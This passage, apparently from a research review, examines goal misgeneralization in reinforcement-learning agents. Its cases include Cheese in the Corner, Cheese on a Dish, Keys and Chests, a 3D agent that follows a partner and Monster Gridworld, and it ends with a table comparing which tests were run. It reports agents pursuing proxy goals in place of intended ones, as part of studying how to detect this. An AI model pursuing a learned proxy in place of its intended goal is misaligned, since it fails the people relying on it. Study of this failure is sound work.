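- In *Cheese in the Corner*, the goal is the cheese and the proxy is the top-left corner.
- In *Cheese on a Dish*, the goal is the cheese and the proxy is a dish that usually holds it.
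- *Keys and Chests* has 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test, so the proxy is collecting keys.

The researchers varied the share of *distinguishing* training levels, their term for levels where the goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. They scored each agent by its average reward on 256 distinguishing levels. Agents trained on random draws from a fixed mix misgeneralized unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10 per cent of the mix in the corner and keys tasks, or about 1 per cent in the dish task.

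Levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal have little effect when they are rare, because training seldom finds a perfect policy. If 1 per cent of levels are of this kind and the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 per cent of the average reward. Training that stops within 1 per cent of the best possible average can therefore leave that policy in place.

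*Minimax-regret* training is meant to fix this by choosing levels where the agent has high *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. These tend to be the levels where the proxy fails. In Cheese in the Corner, all the versions tested generalized correctly when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing levels. The most advanced version, which could edit levels and was given the best possible reward for each, generalized correctly in all three worlds at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to 1 level in 100,000. When the same method had to estimate the best possible reward, it did worse in Keys and Chests than training on the fixed mix.

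In Cheese in the Corner, these measures mostly could not distinguish a directional bias from a navigational target. A low reward shows that the agent missed the cheese, and the researchers confirm that misgeneralizing agents did well at the proxy goal, so they were reaching the corner. But an agent biased toward moving up and left might also reach the corner if it could work its way around obstacles.

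Cheese on a Dish is more informative because the dish and the cheese can be anywhere. An agent that reliably goes to the dish must be responding to the dish's position. This rules out a directional bias, but it doesn't rule out the straight-line rule without results from individual junctions.

The most useful measure for this question is a map showing whether the mouse reaches the cheese in each of 122 positions, with the walls and the mouse's start fixed. An agent that seeks the cheese should reach it in almost every position. One that ignores the cheese should reach it only when it lies on the agent's path, so the map partly reveals that path. In a maze where the route to the corner first leads right, an agent seeking the corner would collect cheese placed along that route, while an agent biased toward the upper left would collect cheese placed in the nearest blind alley. The published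 maps come from a single maze, and the researchers used them to compare training methods, not to distinguish a directional bias from a target.

### A partner and a set of shields

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that follows a moving object. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a 3D world with obstacles. In training, a partner often led it to the spheres in the correct order but sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order once the partner was gone.

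Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent kept following it and scored far below a random policy, even though it could observe its penalties. A bias toward a fixed direction cannot explain this, because the partner's path changes with the order of the spheres.

The obstacles are a limited test of whether the agent can find a detour, because the partner has already found a way round them and the agent can get through by staying close behind. The agent might also be copying the partner's turns instead of heading for the partner. Either description would count as a goal under Shah and colleagues' definition, which only requires that the agent's behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well. An experimenter could tell the two apart by suddenly moving the partner to the far side of a long wall. An agent that copies turns would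 repeat the partner's next movements, while an agent heading for the partner would go round the wall.

*Monster Gridworld*, from the same paper, is a simpler case. The agent moves in an open 14×14 grid, where apples give a reward, monsters cause a penalty and shields destroy monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. At that stage, agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields at roughly the rate of a random agent.

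That comparison is good evidence that shields attract the agents trained on short episodes, since chance encounters would have produced the lower rate. But the grid has no walls, so the straight-line rule and a navigational target would produce the same behavior everywhere in it.

None of these studies reports an overshoot test or a test with a newly blocked route, so the table covers only the other object and detour tests.

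| Case | Object moved | Object hidden or removed | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem or red line in Procgen mazes | Chose the gem in 89% of runs | Not run | Mazes have dead ends, but no junction results |
| Gem or line in 5×5 mazes | Reached an object in 4 steps | Some agents took 38 steps, against 96 at random | No blind alleys |
| Keys and Chests in Procgen | Went out of its way for surplus keys; no counts | Not run for keys or icons | No junction results |
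| Pairs of objects in 8×8 mazes | Stable preferences across 276 pairs | Not run | Few deep blind alleys; no junction results |
| Cheese in the Corner | Often missed moved cheese if such levels were rare in training | Not run | No junction results |
| Cheese on a Dish | Went to the dish if separate cheese was rare in training | Not run | No junction results |
| Partner in a 3D world | Followed the partner, even in a bad order | Continued in the remembered order during training | Partner leads the way round obstacles |
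| Monster Gridworld | Collected shields more often than chance | Not run for shields | No walls |
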